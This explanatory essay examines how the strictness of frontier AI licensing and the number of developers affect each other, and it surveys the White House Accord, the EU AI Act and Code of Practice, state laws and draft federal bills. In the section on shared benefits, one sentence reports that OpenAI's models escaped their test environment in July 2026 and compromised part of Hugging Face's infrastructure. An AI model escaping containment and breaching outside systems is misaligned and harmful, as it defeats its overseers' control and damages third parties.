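# Frontier AI licensing: how the strictness of the rules and the number of developers determine each other

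## What do stringency, entry and commitment mean in AI licensing?

Frontier AI licensing is a proposed form of regulation under which a company would need a government's permission before training or releasing one of the most capable AI models. The permission would come with conditions, such as tests for dangerous abilities, protection against theft and scrutiny by outside experts. Meeting these conditions would take money and time, so a company deciding whether to build such a model would have to guess how strict they will be, and a government setting them would have to consider how many companies will still want to build one.

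"Frontier AI" has two definitions in common use. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines it by danger, as general-purpose models so capable that they could pose severe risks to public safety. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) defines it by rank, as general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones. The choice affects the count of developers, because a company that stands still while its rivals advance can drop out of the frontier under the second definition but not under the first. Either way the group is small, because few companies can afford the computing power that such models need.

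### Licences to develop and licences to deploy

Anderljung and colleagues gave the proposal its standard early form. They described three ways to make developers follow safety standards: voluntary self-certification, enforcement by a supervisory authority that can fine or publicly name violators, and state licensing, which acts before harm occurs rather than after. Air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking all require similar permission. In their white paper, they reserved licensing for the riskiest AI, where milder methods are not enough, and warned that requiring it for the models of 2023 could burden developers disproportionately. The United States still has no such licence. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an October 2026 opinion piece in Common Dreams, calls for one.

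A deployment licence governs release. The developer may train any model but must show that the model meets safety standards before offering it widely, much as a drug company must test a medicine before selling it. A development licence governs the training itself. Its conditions might include security against theft, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each new training run.

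Anderljung and colleagues gave two main reasons for adding the earlier check. The first is that someone could steal or leak a model before its release. The second is that developers use models internally and test them on small groups long before a public launch, which blurs the line between development and deployment in practice. Approval at the development stage is rarer in other industries, but it exists. In the United States, experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone may test them, and most people who handle certain dangerous pathogens have to register with the government and submit to inspections. Nuclear power has both checks. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) points out that a reactor's developer needs a permit to build it and a separate licence to operate it.

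*Certified Safe* (2024) details a two-gate scheme modelled mainly on how the US aviation authority certifies types of aircraft. It calls this approval regulation: a firm may not market a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator has approved it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety. The scheme covers any model whose planned training exceeds a high compute threshold. Before training, the developer applies for authorization by submitting a timeline, estimates of how the model's capabilities will progress and evidence of its security measures. During training, which is monitored, the regulator lists requirements for release and the developer plans an experiment to meet each one. After training, the model undergoes the experiments and, if it passes, receives a deployment card that sets out the legal conditions of use.

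The regime's *stringency*, *s*, is how demanding these requirements are, from the length of the list to the difficulty of the experiments. The number of developers operating under the regime is *n*. A government can license the company or license each training run and release, but *n* counts companies in both cases.

### Building, joining and obeying

Debates about whether regulation "drives developers away" often run together three decisions that a company makes at different times and for different reasons.

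A company's decision whether to build frontier models depends on the profit it expects after paying for chips, staff and compliance. Economists call entry endogenous when the number of developers, *n*, results from these decisions instead of being fixed.

Joining a regime is a separate decision from building frontier models only where the regime is optional. For example, six AI and chip companies signed voluntary commitments at the White House in September 2026. A company can build frontier models without signing such a document, in which case it does not count toward *n*.

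Finally, a developer inside the regime can follow the rules or break them. *Certified Safe* treats secret violations as a serious problem for its own scheme, because a company with permission to train a model could start using it internally once it is trained, before anyone has approved it. A developer that cheats still counts towards *n*, so a regime with many members may still provide little safety.

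Under a mandatory licence, a company cannot decide whether to join separately from deciding whether to build. It can lawfully stay outside in three ways. It can stop offering its models where the licence applies, train them in another country, or keep them below the threshold at which the rules begin. If a country regulates only what happens on its own territory, a company that moves its data centre abroad avoids the development licence but still needs a deployment licence to sell to customers at home. Of the three options, only staying below the threshold avoids both licences, and it means giving up the frontier product.

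### Who gains, who pays and who enters

In economics, a *public good* is something that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others, and that nobody can keep anyone from enjoying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives national defence as an example. A lower risk of an AI catastrophe is also a public good, because it protects even the developers who spent nothing on safety.

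An *excludable benefit* is one that can be withheld from some people. CORE Econ's *Unit 10 Market successes and failures*, a textbook chapter, uses the name "club good" for an excludable benefit that does not run out as more people use it. A safety certificate that customers trust would come close to being a club good. Other excludable benefits do run out, such as access to the latest AI chips, since a chip that one developer holds is unavailable to the rest. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that this access could depend on taking part in a regulatory scheme. Whether or not a benefit runs out, it matters to the decision to join only if the regulator can withhold it from outsiders.

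An *externality* is an effect on people who took no part in a transaction. If a developer sells access to a model and the buyer uses it to attack a hospital's computers, the harm to the patients is an externality of the sale.

*Free-riding* means enjoying a shared benefit while leaving its cost to others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a numerical example about two neighbours and a radio station, which also applies to two AI developers and a shared programme of safety research. Suppose the programme costs 150 and is worth 100 to each developer. If they split the bill, each gains 25. But each does better by not paying. If the other pays, it gains 100 instead of 25, and if the other does not, it gets zero instead of losing 50. So neither pays and the programme never starts, although both would have gained by splitting the bill.

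*Free entry* describes a market that firms keep joining until the next one would lose money. In the model in *Free entry and social inefficiency* (Mankiw and Whinston, 1986), each firm first decides whether to pay a set-up cost, and the firms that pay it then compete. The number of firms settles at *n* when profit per firm, after the set-up cost, is at least zero with *n* firms and would be below zero with *n* + 1. For example, if five AI developers can each cover the cost of their data centres and licences but six could not, five will enter.

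That number isn't necessarily the best one for society. Part of what a new firm earns is business taken from existing firms, which is a gain for the new firm but not overall. In one of Mankiw and Whinston's examples, with identical products, seven firms enter where three would be best, and a licensing fee would improve the outcome. When products differ and customers value variety, too few firms can enter instead. The model assumes identical firms, but frontier developers differ, so its numbers are no guide to how many there should be.

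A *sunk cost* is one that a company cannot get back by leaving. For example, Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) reports that by October 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over a decade, and that roughly 80 percent of its contractual obligations either could not be cancelled or had to be paid regardless of use. According to Mint's *Explained*, Anthropic has to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services through April 2036, and if it uses less, it pays the difference. Some large commitments are not sunk. A deal for computing capacity associated with SpaceX could cost Anthropic up to $84.5 billion, but Observer notes that the company can largely cancel it with 90 days' notice. Even a contract that cannot be cancelled is sunk only to the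 extent that the buyer cannot resell the capacity or use it for something else.

### Announce, invest, revise

Sunk costs matter to a regulator because they change what developers can do in response to a new rule. The order of events is this:

1. **Announce.** The regulator publishes the conditions for a licence.
2. **Invest.** Developers that expect to make a profit under the rules sign contracts for chips and power, hire staff and train models.
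3. **Revise.** The regulator looks at the conditions again, now that the developers have spent the money.

Under *commitment*, the regulator fixes stringency before developers invest and cannot change it afterwards. Under *discretion*, the regulator sets or resets stringency after they have invested.

Leaving the last step open can make outcomes worse, even though the regulator will know more by then. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed why. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2004), a summary of their work for lay readers, gives a simple example: a government promises a tax cut to firms that invest, then withdraws it after they have invested, because it wants the revenue and no longer needs to encourage the investment. Firms that expect this do not invest in the first place. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) stresses that the problem arises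 even when policymakers have good aims and understand the effects of their actions. Short-sightedness is not the cause either. The new policy is the best one available at the moment of revision, but choosing it then ignores how the expectation of it affected earlier decisions.

AI licensing resembles two of Kydland and Prescott's examples, in which governments face opposite temptations. In the first, once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to refuse it a patent and let everyone use it, so a government that isn't bound by its promises gives inventors less than it needed to promise them to encourage invention. A regulator that tightens its rules after developers have built their data centres treats them in the same way. In the second, the government would prefer that nobody built on a flood plain, but people build there anyway because they know it will put up dams to protect the houses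 once they exist. A regulator that relaxes its rules because a large developer has become too important to close is in the same position as that government. Formal models are needed to determine which temptation is stronger.

A regulator can commit to a rule that varies with circumstances. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that the rule must set out the different responses in advance. For example, a licence could double testing requirements if a model passes a stated level of hacking ability. Schuett and colleagues distinguish specific rules, such as a prescribed test protocol, from broad principles, such as a duty to be "safe and secure". A licence based on a broad principle is too vague for commitment, because a developer learns only after investing how much work it involves. Schuett and colleagues still recommend starting with principles under close oversight and moving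 towards rules over time, because the risks are poorly understood and many safety practices are new. Their advice assumes that frontier developers can handle the uncertainty.

The revision step can be abrupt. In June 2026, when Congress had passed no federal AI law, the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The case involved no licence and no broken licensing promise, but the government made its demand after the company had built and trained the models.

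### A yardstick for too much and too little

For the economic question, *over-regulation* means stringency above what the same regulator would have chosen under commitment, and *under-regulation* means stringency below it. This is narrower than the meaning in everyday debate, where "over-regulation" means rules heavier than the speaker thinks wise. Anderljung and colleagues use the word roughly in the everyday way when they weigh the danger of stifling innovation against the danger of moving too slowly.

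In an invented example, a regulator that could bind itself would require four weeks of outside testing before each release, having weighed the added safety against the developers that a longer delay would keep away. A regulator that can't bind itself over-regulates if it waits until developers have invested and then requires eight weeks, because hardly any of them would now leave. It under-regulates if it requires only two weeks because it is afraid to delay a company that many customers rely on. Both terms are measured against the four-week rule, not against the preferences of a campaigner who wants twenty weeks or a developer who wants none.

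This measure takes the regulator's aims as given, so it cannot detect bad ones. An agency that served the established companies and kept its word to them would score perfectly. Over-regulation can also happen without a broken promise. Developers that foresee the eight weeks will plan for them, some will decide not to enter, and the regulator may as well announce eight weeks from the start. An observer would then see a stable rule and a small industry, but no evidence that both could have been different.

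The problem of licensing frontier AI comes down to three questions. The first is whether the benefits of the regime are a public good for developers, so that each is tempted to leave the cost to the rest, or whether enough of those benefits go only to members. The second is where *s* and *n* settle when developers and the regulator respond to each other. The third is whether a regulator that cannot bind itself regulates too much or too little. No single published model covers all three. Models of AI races deal with rivalry between developers, the theory of approval regulation with a firm that seeks a regulator's permission, and enforcement theory with cheating. Environmental economics is the most useful for agreements that parties may decline to join and for standards that change the number of firms.

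## Which frontier AI regimes exist in 2026, and who comes under them?

As of December 2026, a frontier developer can come under safety rules in two ways. It can sign up voluntarily, as six companies did at the White House in September, or it can grow past a size threshold set by law, as in the European Union and California. The number of developers under a voluntary regime therefore shows how many found it worth joining, while the number under a mandatory regime depends on where lawmakers set the threshold and how many companies have exceeded it.

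### Signing at the White House

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. By December the White House was listing Elon Musk's SpaceX instead of his AI company, xAI.

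Each company promised four layers of control. Technical controls would track what a model can do during training and use, especially in hacking, biology and chemistry, and stop it from breaking into other systems. An internal team would check that these controls work and fix them if they don't. An outside auditor or evaluator would make its own assessment, and an independent board committee would receive everyone's reports.

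The Accord does not specify how strict these checks must be. It names no common auditor and no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company can keep the promise by hiring either a demanding auditor or a lenient one, so each signatory largely chooses how strict its checks are.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards, which could make their checks more alike. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, warns that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns and notes that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

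The September text contained no dates, but the White House published a timetable after the administration's AI task force met the companies on 3 December (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. The companies only say they "will aim to" have the board committee meet by the January date, according to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet all its own deadlines before any auditor had reported.

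A company that misses one of the Accord's deadlines faces no penalty. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes it as legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign. The Accord's language covers every company that trains and deploys frontier models, with no size threshold, but it puts no duty on a company that does not sign.

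A separate federal scheme comes closer to checking models before release. In June 2026 the president ordered a voluntary process for the government to examine frontier models before the public could use them (Crowell & Moring). By late July the framework was reportedly close to final, but it was still unclear how the review would work, which models would count as frontier and whether developers could really decline (Hess, 2026, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*).

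### The European Union's threshold

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that place a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever they are based. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes two tiers of duties. Every provider must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most advanced models, must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report incidents. These risks include help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control over the model.

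The Act presumes that a model belongs in the upper tier if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic calculations), a threshold that serves as a proxy for capability. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's safety code argued that the core of the legal definition is whether a model matches or exceeds the most advanced ones. In their July 2025 statement, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, they said they had drafted the code assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties.

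A threshold set at a fixed number of operations is a poor way to keep the group that small. As developers use more computing power, models that are no longer near the frontier also pass it. The drafting chairs cited estimates that hundreds of models would do so within a few years. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. The threshold can also miss capable models, because better training methods can produce the same ability with fewer operations. *Article 51* of the Act lets the Commission change the threshold for such reasons.

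These figures count different things. One company can train several models above the threshold, so "tens of models" does not necessarily mean tens of developers. Still, if the threshold stays the same, the number of developers with frontier duties in Europe can rise as companies behind the frontier cross it.

The European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Wright (2026) reported in *AI Round-Up* that on 24 August the Office sent leading AI developers formal requests for details of their security practices.

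The largest fine for a provider of a general-purpose model is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

### What a signature on the EU Code earns

The EU also has a voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Unlike the Accord, it is backed by law. Providers have the same duties under the AI Act whether or not they sign, and signing changes only how they show that they comply. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter concerns only providers of models with systemic risk, though others may sign it.

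The advantages of signing are mostly administrative. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that, for signatories, the AI Office focuses on whether they follow the Code. A provider that does not sign has to report its own measures and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code's measures one by one. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models. A provider that opts out of a chapter loses these advantages for the duties that chapter covers.

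The AI Office was also lenient with early signatories until August 2026. If a signatory had not yet carried out every commitment, the Office treated it as acting in good faith and did not count the gap as a breach of the Act. This advantage has expired, because the European Commission promised full enforcement with fines from 2 August 2026. Signatories still face less paperwork and uncertainty, and this benefit is excludable because the Commission can withhold it from companies that don't sign. But it is modest compared with access to the European market, which non-signers keep as long as they comply with the Act in some other way.

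Kroet (2025) reported about 26 initial signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in August 2025. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed in full, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright rules. Signatories may withdraw at any time, but the list could also be shorter because the Commission names only those that agree to be named and, it warns, new signatures can take time to appear.

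The list also overstates how many frontier developers have joined, because it includes companies such as IBM, ServiceNow and the Italian telecoms firm Fastweb, which are not competing to build the most capable models. Signing the whole Code adds little burden for a company with no systemic-risk model, since the demanding safety chapter does not apply unless the company volunteers a model for it.

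Meta is the best-known company to refuse to sign the Code. It announced its decision on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code appeared, according to UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* (2025), a French law firm's commentary. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are also missing from the Commission's list of signatories.

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the Accord and the Code in full. Microsoft and Amazon signed only the Code, and Meta did the reverse. Meta's choices fit the idea that a company prefers a promise with no penalties to one that a regulator will check. Microsoft's and Amazon's choices do not, since they joined only the stricter regime. They had a reason to sign the Code, because European law would have applied to them anyway and signing made compliance easier. The Accord offered no comparable benefit. Two documents and a handful of companies are too few to separate these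 motives from politics or from objections to particular clauses, such as those on copyright.

### California, New York and Illinois

Several US states have acted on frontier AI, but Congress has not. California came first with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. He had vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, a year earlier over concerns that it was too broad and not properly based on risk, according to *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), a paper from the technology industry association CCIA.

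Under SB 53, a company becomes a "frontier developer" when it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. It becomes a "large frontier developer", with the fullest duties, if it and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A large frontier developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, publish information about each new frontier model, and report serious safety incidents to the state. According to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*, the law's standard for a catastrophic risk is serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage.

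The state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, including for failing to follow the framework that the company itself wrote and published. A stricter framework is easier to break, which gives developers a reason to promise less.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, closely follows the Californian design and, as amended, uses the same two thresholds. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois went further with SB 315, which adds safety audits, as Crowell & Moring note. California has since moved in the same direction, passing laws in the autumn of 2026 that create a process for validating AI auditors.

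*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that these laws and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts share a core requirement that developers adopt and publish a safety framework. In the EU, the Code's safety chapter also starts from a framework that the developer writes, and signatories set their own levels of acceptable risk. But the chapter requires the framework to be "state of the art". If one developer finds a better way to test for a danger, the others may have to adopt it, so the requirements can become stricter without any change to the text. California's law does not tie one company's duties to another's practice as directly.

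Because the thresholds differ, a company can be a frontier developer in one place but not in another. Suppose a start-up trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, sells it in Europe and earns $200 million a year. The EU would presume that the model poses systemic risk, but SB 53 would not apply. Suppose instead that a research laboratory trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, spends $2 billion a year on research and sells nothing. In California it is a frontier developer, but it is exempt from the duties that apply only to companies with large revenue. In the EU, the laboratory has no duties for the model until it places the model on the market.

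### Bills before Congress

Several federal laws have been proposed. A member of the House of Representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act in the summer of 2026. According to Crowell & Moring, its main elements are internal risk management, strong corporate governance and evaluation by independent third parties, much as in the Accord and the state laws. Unlike the Accord, the Act would be mandatory.

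Anthropic, which would itself come under such a law, began circulating its own draft bill in October 2026. According to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, developers would have to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce. Outside evaluators registered with the department would regularly review each developer and its models. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a kind named in the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours.

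The draft builds on a policy framework that Anthropic published in June 2026. To come under the framework, a company would have to train very large models and also have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. The spending test would cover the research laboratory in the example above, which SB 53's revenue test leaves out. It would also make it harder for a well-funded company to avoid the rules by delaying its first product. Smaller developers would have no duties, so the rules would bind only Anthropic and its largest rivals.

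The bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Developers would face one set of rules in place of several, but the final text would determine whether those rules were stricter. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, wrote on X that the draft was "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, The Straits Times reported. Anthropic had written in June that, without a strong federal law, states should keep full authority to legislate.

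In the Senate, Maria Cantwell has proposed a framework, and John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have worked on another draft. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute on Cantwell's framework, Londono (2026) argues that a federal law could help both consumers and industry, but only if it replaces the states' differing rules.

### Is any of these regimes a licence?

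None of the frontier AI regimes in force in December 2026 is a licensing regime in the strict sense, because they allow a developer that has heard nothing from the regulator to go ahead, whereas a licence would require it to wait.

The EU comes closest to licensing frontier AI. A signatory of the Code's safety chapter must finalize its safety framework at least two weeks before placing a model on the market. It must also complete a full risk assessment before release and report its measures to the AI Office. These steps resemble an application for a deployment licence, but the developer does not need the office's approval to release the model. The US government's review would also take place before release, but it is officially voluntary. Under Anthropic's draft, release would be lawful unless the government persuaded a judge to stop it.

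Existing regimes instead mostly require developers to write down a safety standard, follow it and let others check. Complying costs money, so stringency can still affect whether developers build, join or obey. Regulators in these regimes have less control over stringency than a licensing authority would, because they cannot hold back a release until the developer meets their conditions.

The table shows the regimes as they stood in December 2026, with Anthropic's draft for comparison.

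| Regime | Route in | Threshold | Number covered | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Voluntary signature | None | 6 companies | None |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary signature | None for signing; safety chapter meant for systemic-risk models | 21 companies in full, xAI in part | None of its own; non-signers face closer scrutiny |
| EU AI Act, duties for systemic-risk models | Automatic, for models on the EU market | Presumed above 10^25 operations | 5 to 15 providers, as the Code's drafters assumed in 2025 | Up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
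| State laws of California, New York and Illinois | Automatic | California and New York: above 10^26 operations, with the fullest duties above $500 million in revenue | Probably a handful of large companies | California: up to $1 million per violation; New York: up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | Automatic, if enacted | Very large models, plus over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | None yet | A court could block a dangerous model |

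## Are the benefits of a licensing regime a public good for developers?

Only some of the benefits are public goods. A lower chance of a disaster that turns the public against AI helps every developer, including those that did nothing to reduce the risk, whereas permission to sell a frontier model helps only the company that holds the licence. A developer can therefore be glad that a regime exists and still prefer to stay out of it.

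### Which benefits reach outsiders?

Safety is the clearest public good. When a licence condition prevents a disaster at one company, its rivals also avoid the backlash, and no regulator could withhold that benefit from an unlicensed developer.

Companies have too little incentive to provide this kind of safety on their own. One reason, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), is that many AI harms fall on third parties. Another, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), is that developers free-ride on one another.

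Safety research and shared test methods spread in much the same way. Once a laboratory publishes a reliable test of a model's hacking ability, its rivals can use it too. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) gives two reasons to expect too little exploratory research of this kind: its results spill over to competitors, and its costs come up front. A regime could keep its test methods secret from outsiders, but then they would hardly serve as an industry standard.

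A better-informed regulator also benefits developers other than the one that informed it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office as well as the public, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, a commentary from LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI. The Office can use such a report to supervise every developer, while the embarrassment falls on OpenAI. Similarly, the first applicants for a licence may face delays while the regulator learns its job, and later applicants benefit from what it has learned. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) treats the registration of frontier models as infrastructure that governments need to make and apply rules at all. Developers may not welcome the rules that follow,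 since a better-informed regulator may also demand more of them.

Market access is not a public good, because a government can stop an unlicensed company from selling. It can also reserve legal protection for licensed developers. For instance, a law could let them cite their licence in court as evidence of reasonable care. The EU gives signatories of its Code of Practice lighter paperwork, which is a weaker benefit of the same kind.

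Public confidence is a public good for developers if customers judge AI as a whole, because all developers then share the extra sales. If customers can tell a licensed model from an unlicensed one, the licensed developer wins those sales. Trout finds that consumers can judge everyday reliability fairly well, because researchers publish figures on how often models invent facts and reviewers report faulty code. Business customers find this harder to judge because the systems are complex and change quickly. Several insurers now sell cover for AI products, and a developer can show that cover to business customers as a sign of quality. Catastrophes are too rare to provide a similar track record, so customers can't easily tell which developer is more likely to cause one.

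### How one careless developer can harm the rest

Trout uses nuclear power to show how widely the damage from one accident can spread. After the accidents at Three Mile Island in the United States in 1979 and Fukushima in Japan in 2011, public anger and tighter regulation hit each country's whole nuclear industry, including companies that had run their plants well. Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years. Together with the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, these accidents also strengthened anti-nuclear movements in other countries, such as Germany and Switzerland.

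American nuclear plant owners realized after the Three Mile Island accident that they were "hostages of each other". When the owner of the damaged plant sued the manufacturer, embarrassing details about both began to emerge, and other plant owners pressed the two companies to settle. The industry also set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants, grades them and spreads good practice.

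INPO works mostly through peer pressure, but membership also brings an excludable benefit. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, sells policies only to INPO members and uses INPO's inspections when setting their premiums. An operator that left INPO would still benefit from the industry's better reputation but would lose this insurance. The federal regulator can also revoke the licence of a company that ignores its peers.

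Trout expects AI developers to face the same problem. One careless company could set off a new "AI winter", a long collapse of interest and investment, but its competitors would bear most of the loss, so it has a strong incentive to cut corners. Even if every developer meant well, the more of them there are deciding alone whether a model is safe, the more likely it is that one gets it wrong. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, recommends that governments require developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual insurer like the nuclear industry's.

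The comparison with nuclear power may overstate how much AI developers depend on each other. Customers of a careless AI developer can switch to a rival, so an accident could raise the rivals' sales instead of lowering them. The outcome depends on whether customers and lawmakers blame the company or the technology. No AI accident of the relevant size had happened when Trout wrote in December 2025, and the incidents of summer 2026 were not catastrophes either. How much one developer's accident would hurt the others is therefore still a guess based on other industries.

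### When do shared benefits suffice?

A simple condition shows when a developer will comply with safety rules for the sake of a shared benefit. Suppose an industry has *N* developers, counting those outside the regime as well as the *n* inside it. A developer that complies pays a cost *c* and creates value *G* for the industry, for example by preventing an accident that would have reduced everyone's sales. The developers share *G* equally, so the one that complied gets back only *G*/*N*. It may also receive an excludable benefit *x*, which goes only to developers that comply. It complies when

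*G*/*N* + *x* ≥ *c*.

The table uses invented figures, with *G* = 5 and *c* = 2.

| Developers (*N*) | Excludable benefit (*x*) | Return on complying (*G*/*N* + *x*) | Does a developer comply at a cost of 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2.5 | Yes |
| 3 | 0 | 1.67 | No |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | No |
| 5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | Yes |

Without an excludable benefit, five developers miss a gain they could all have had. If all five complied, they would create a total benefit of 25. Each would receive 5 and give up 2 to comply, for a net gain of 3. But if only four comply, the fifth gains 4 by not complying, which is more than the 3 it would gain by joining them. Every developer has the same incentive, so none complies.

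An excludable benefit of 1 would be just enough to bring the five developers back, and 1.5 leaves a margin. The minimum benefit needed is *c* − *G*/*N*, which rises with the number of developers: 0.33 for three, 1 for five and 1.5 for ten. In a very large industry, the excludable benefit would have to cover nearly the whole cost.

The number of developers matters in this argument because they divide a fixed sum. This assumption fits sales, since five companies may share a market that two would have had to themselves, but not a benefit that each developer enjoys in full, such as its own staff's safety from a catastrophe. If complying costs a developer 2 and is worth 1 to every developer, however many there are, nobody complies even in an industry of two. Trout's survey of economic theory gives some support to the argument as it applies to sales. In models of product safety, a firm's concern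 for its reputation does less to keep it careful when it has more competitors.

The condition also covers only the developers. Compliance might be worth 100 to the public and nothing to the industry. Then *G* is zero, and a developer complies only to get *x*. And *x* has to depend on obeying the rules, not just on signing up to them, so a regulator that can't detect cheating can't use *x* to prevent it.

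### How approval can enlarge the market

Public confidence could be worth more to developers than it costs to earn. In *Approval regulation and endogenous consumer confidence*, Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2010) argue that approval regulation, the system used for new medicines, can increase sales even if it hardly improves the products, because buyers become less uncertain about what they are buying. An earlier working paper, *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (2009), sets out the full model.

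The model starts with one firm, one regulator and a product of uncertain quality, though the firm has a better estimate of that quality than the regulator. The firm can run at most two tests, each of which costs money and ends in a public success or failure. It then applies for approval or gives up. The firm is willing to sell a product of modest quality, but the regulator approves a product only if its expected quality is above a higher threshold.

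This invented example meets the model's conditions. A strong product has an expected quality of 0.40, as if it had passed 4 of 10 earlier trials, and a weak one has 0.30. The regulator's bar is 0.41, so neither product can be approved without a test. One successful test raises the strong product to 5/11, or about 0.45, which clears the bar, but raises the weak product only to 4/11, or about 0.36. The regulator sees the success but does not know whether the product is strong or weak, so it may withhold approval until a second test. A second success would raise even the weak product to 5/12, just above the bar.

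Without the regulator, the firm would have sold the product untested, because tests cost money and it could sell without them. The regulator's power to refuse approval therefore produces information that the market would not have had. Even a mixed result reduces uncertainty. If the strong product passes one test and fails the other, its expected quality barely changes, but the variance of the estimate falls by about 14 percent.

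Carpenter and colleagues then suppose that many products go through the same process. Buyers know this, so they are less uncertain about every product, including those they have never used. In the model, a buyer uses one product at a time, learns about it from experience and can switch to another at a cost. Buyers who are less uncertain about the alternatives switch to better products sooner, and more people start buying.

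This result holds for buyers who do not mind risk as such, but it depends on switching costs. If buyers could switch freely, uncertainty might even attract them, since they could try several products and keep the ones that turned out well. Switching is costly for a company that has built an AI model into its operations, but easy for someone who can open a rival's chatbot in another window.

Mandatory approval also prevents free-riding on customers' trust. In an unregulated market, a firm that skips the tests can benefit from the trust that more careful firms have earned. Under mandatory approval, it cannot sell its product until it has done the tests, so trust becomes a club good that benefits only firms with approved products. Some free-riding remains possible if customers can still get unlicensed models from abroad, or models below the regime's threshold, and do not distinguish them from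 licensed ones.

Some evidence suggests that regulation can raise demand. Carpenter and colleagues cite a 2003 study by the economist Marc Law, who found that people consumed more of the foods that American states regulated. Those states tested foods but did not require approval before sale, so the study supports the general idea that regulation gives consumers confidence more than it supports the model.

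In this model, buyers enter the market and there is only one firm, so any effect on the number of developers has to be inferred. Suppose approval raises the industry's total profits by 20 before testing costs, split equally, and each developer has to spend 3 on tests. With five developers, each receives 4 and gains 1 after testing, which could attract a sixth. With ten, each receives 2 and loses 1, which could drive some of them out. The regime can increase the number of developers only if each one's extra profit exceeds its compliance spending plus its losses from rejected products.

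### Does the confidence model fit frontier AI?

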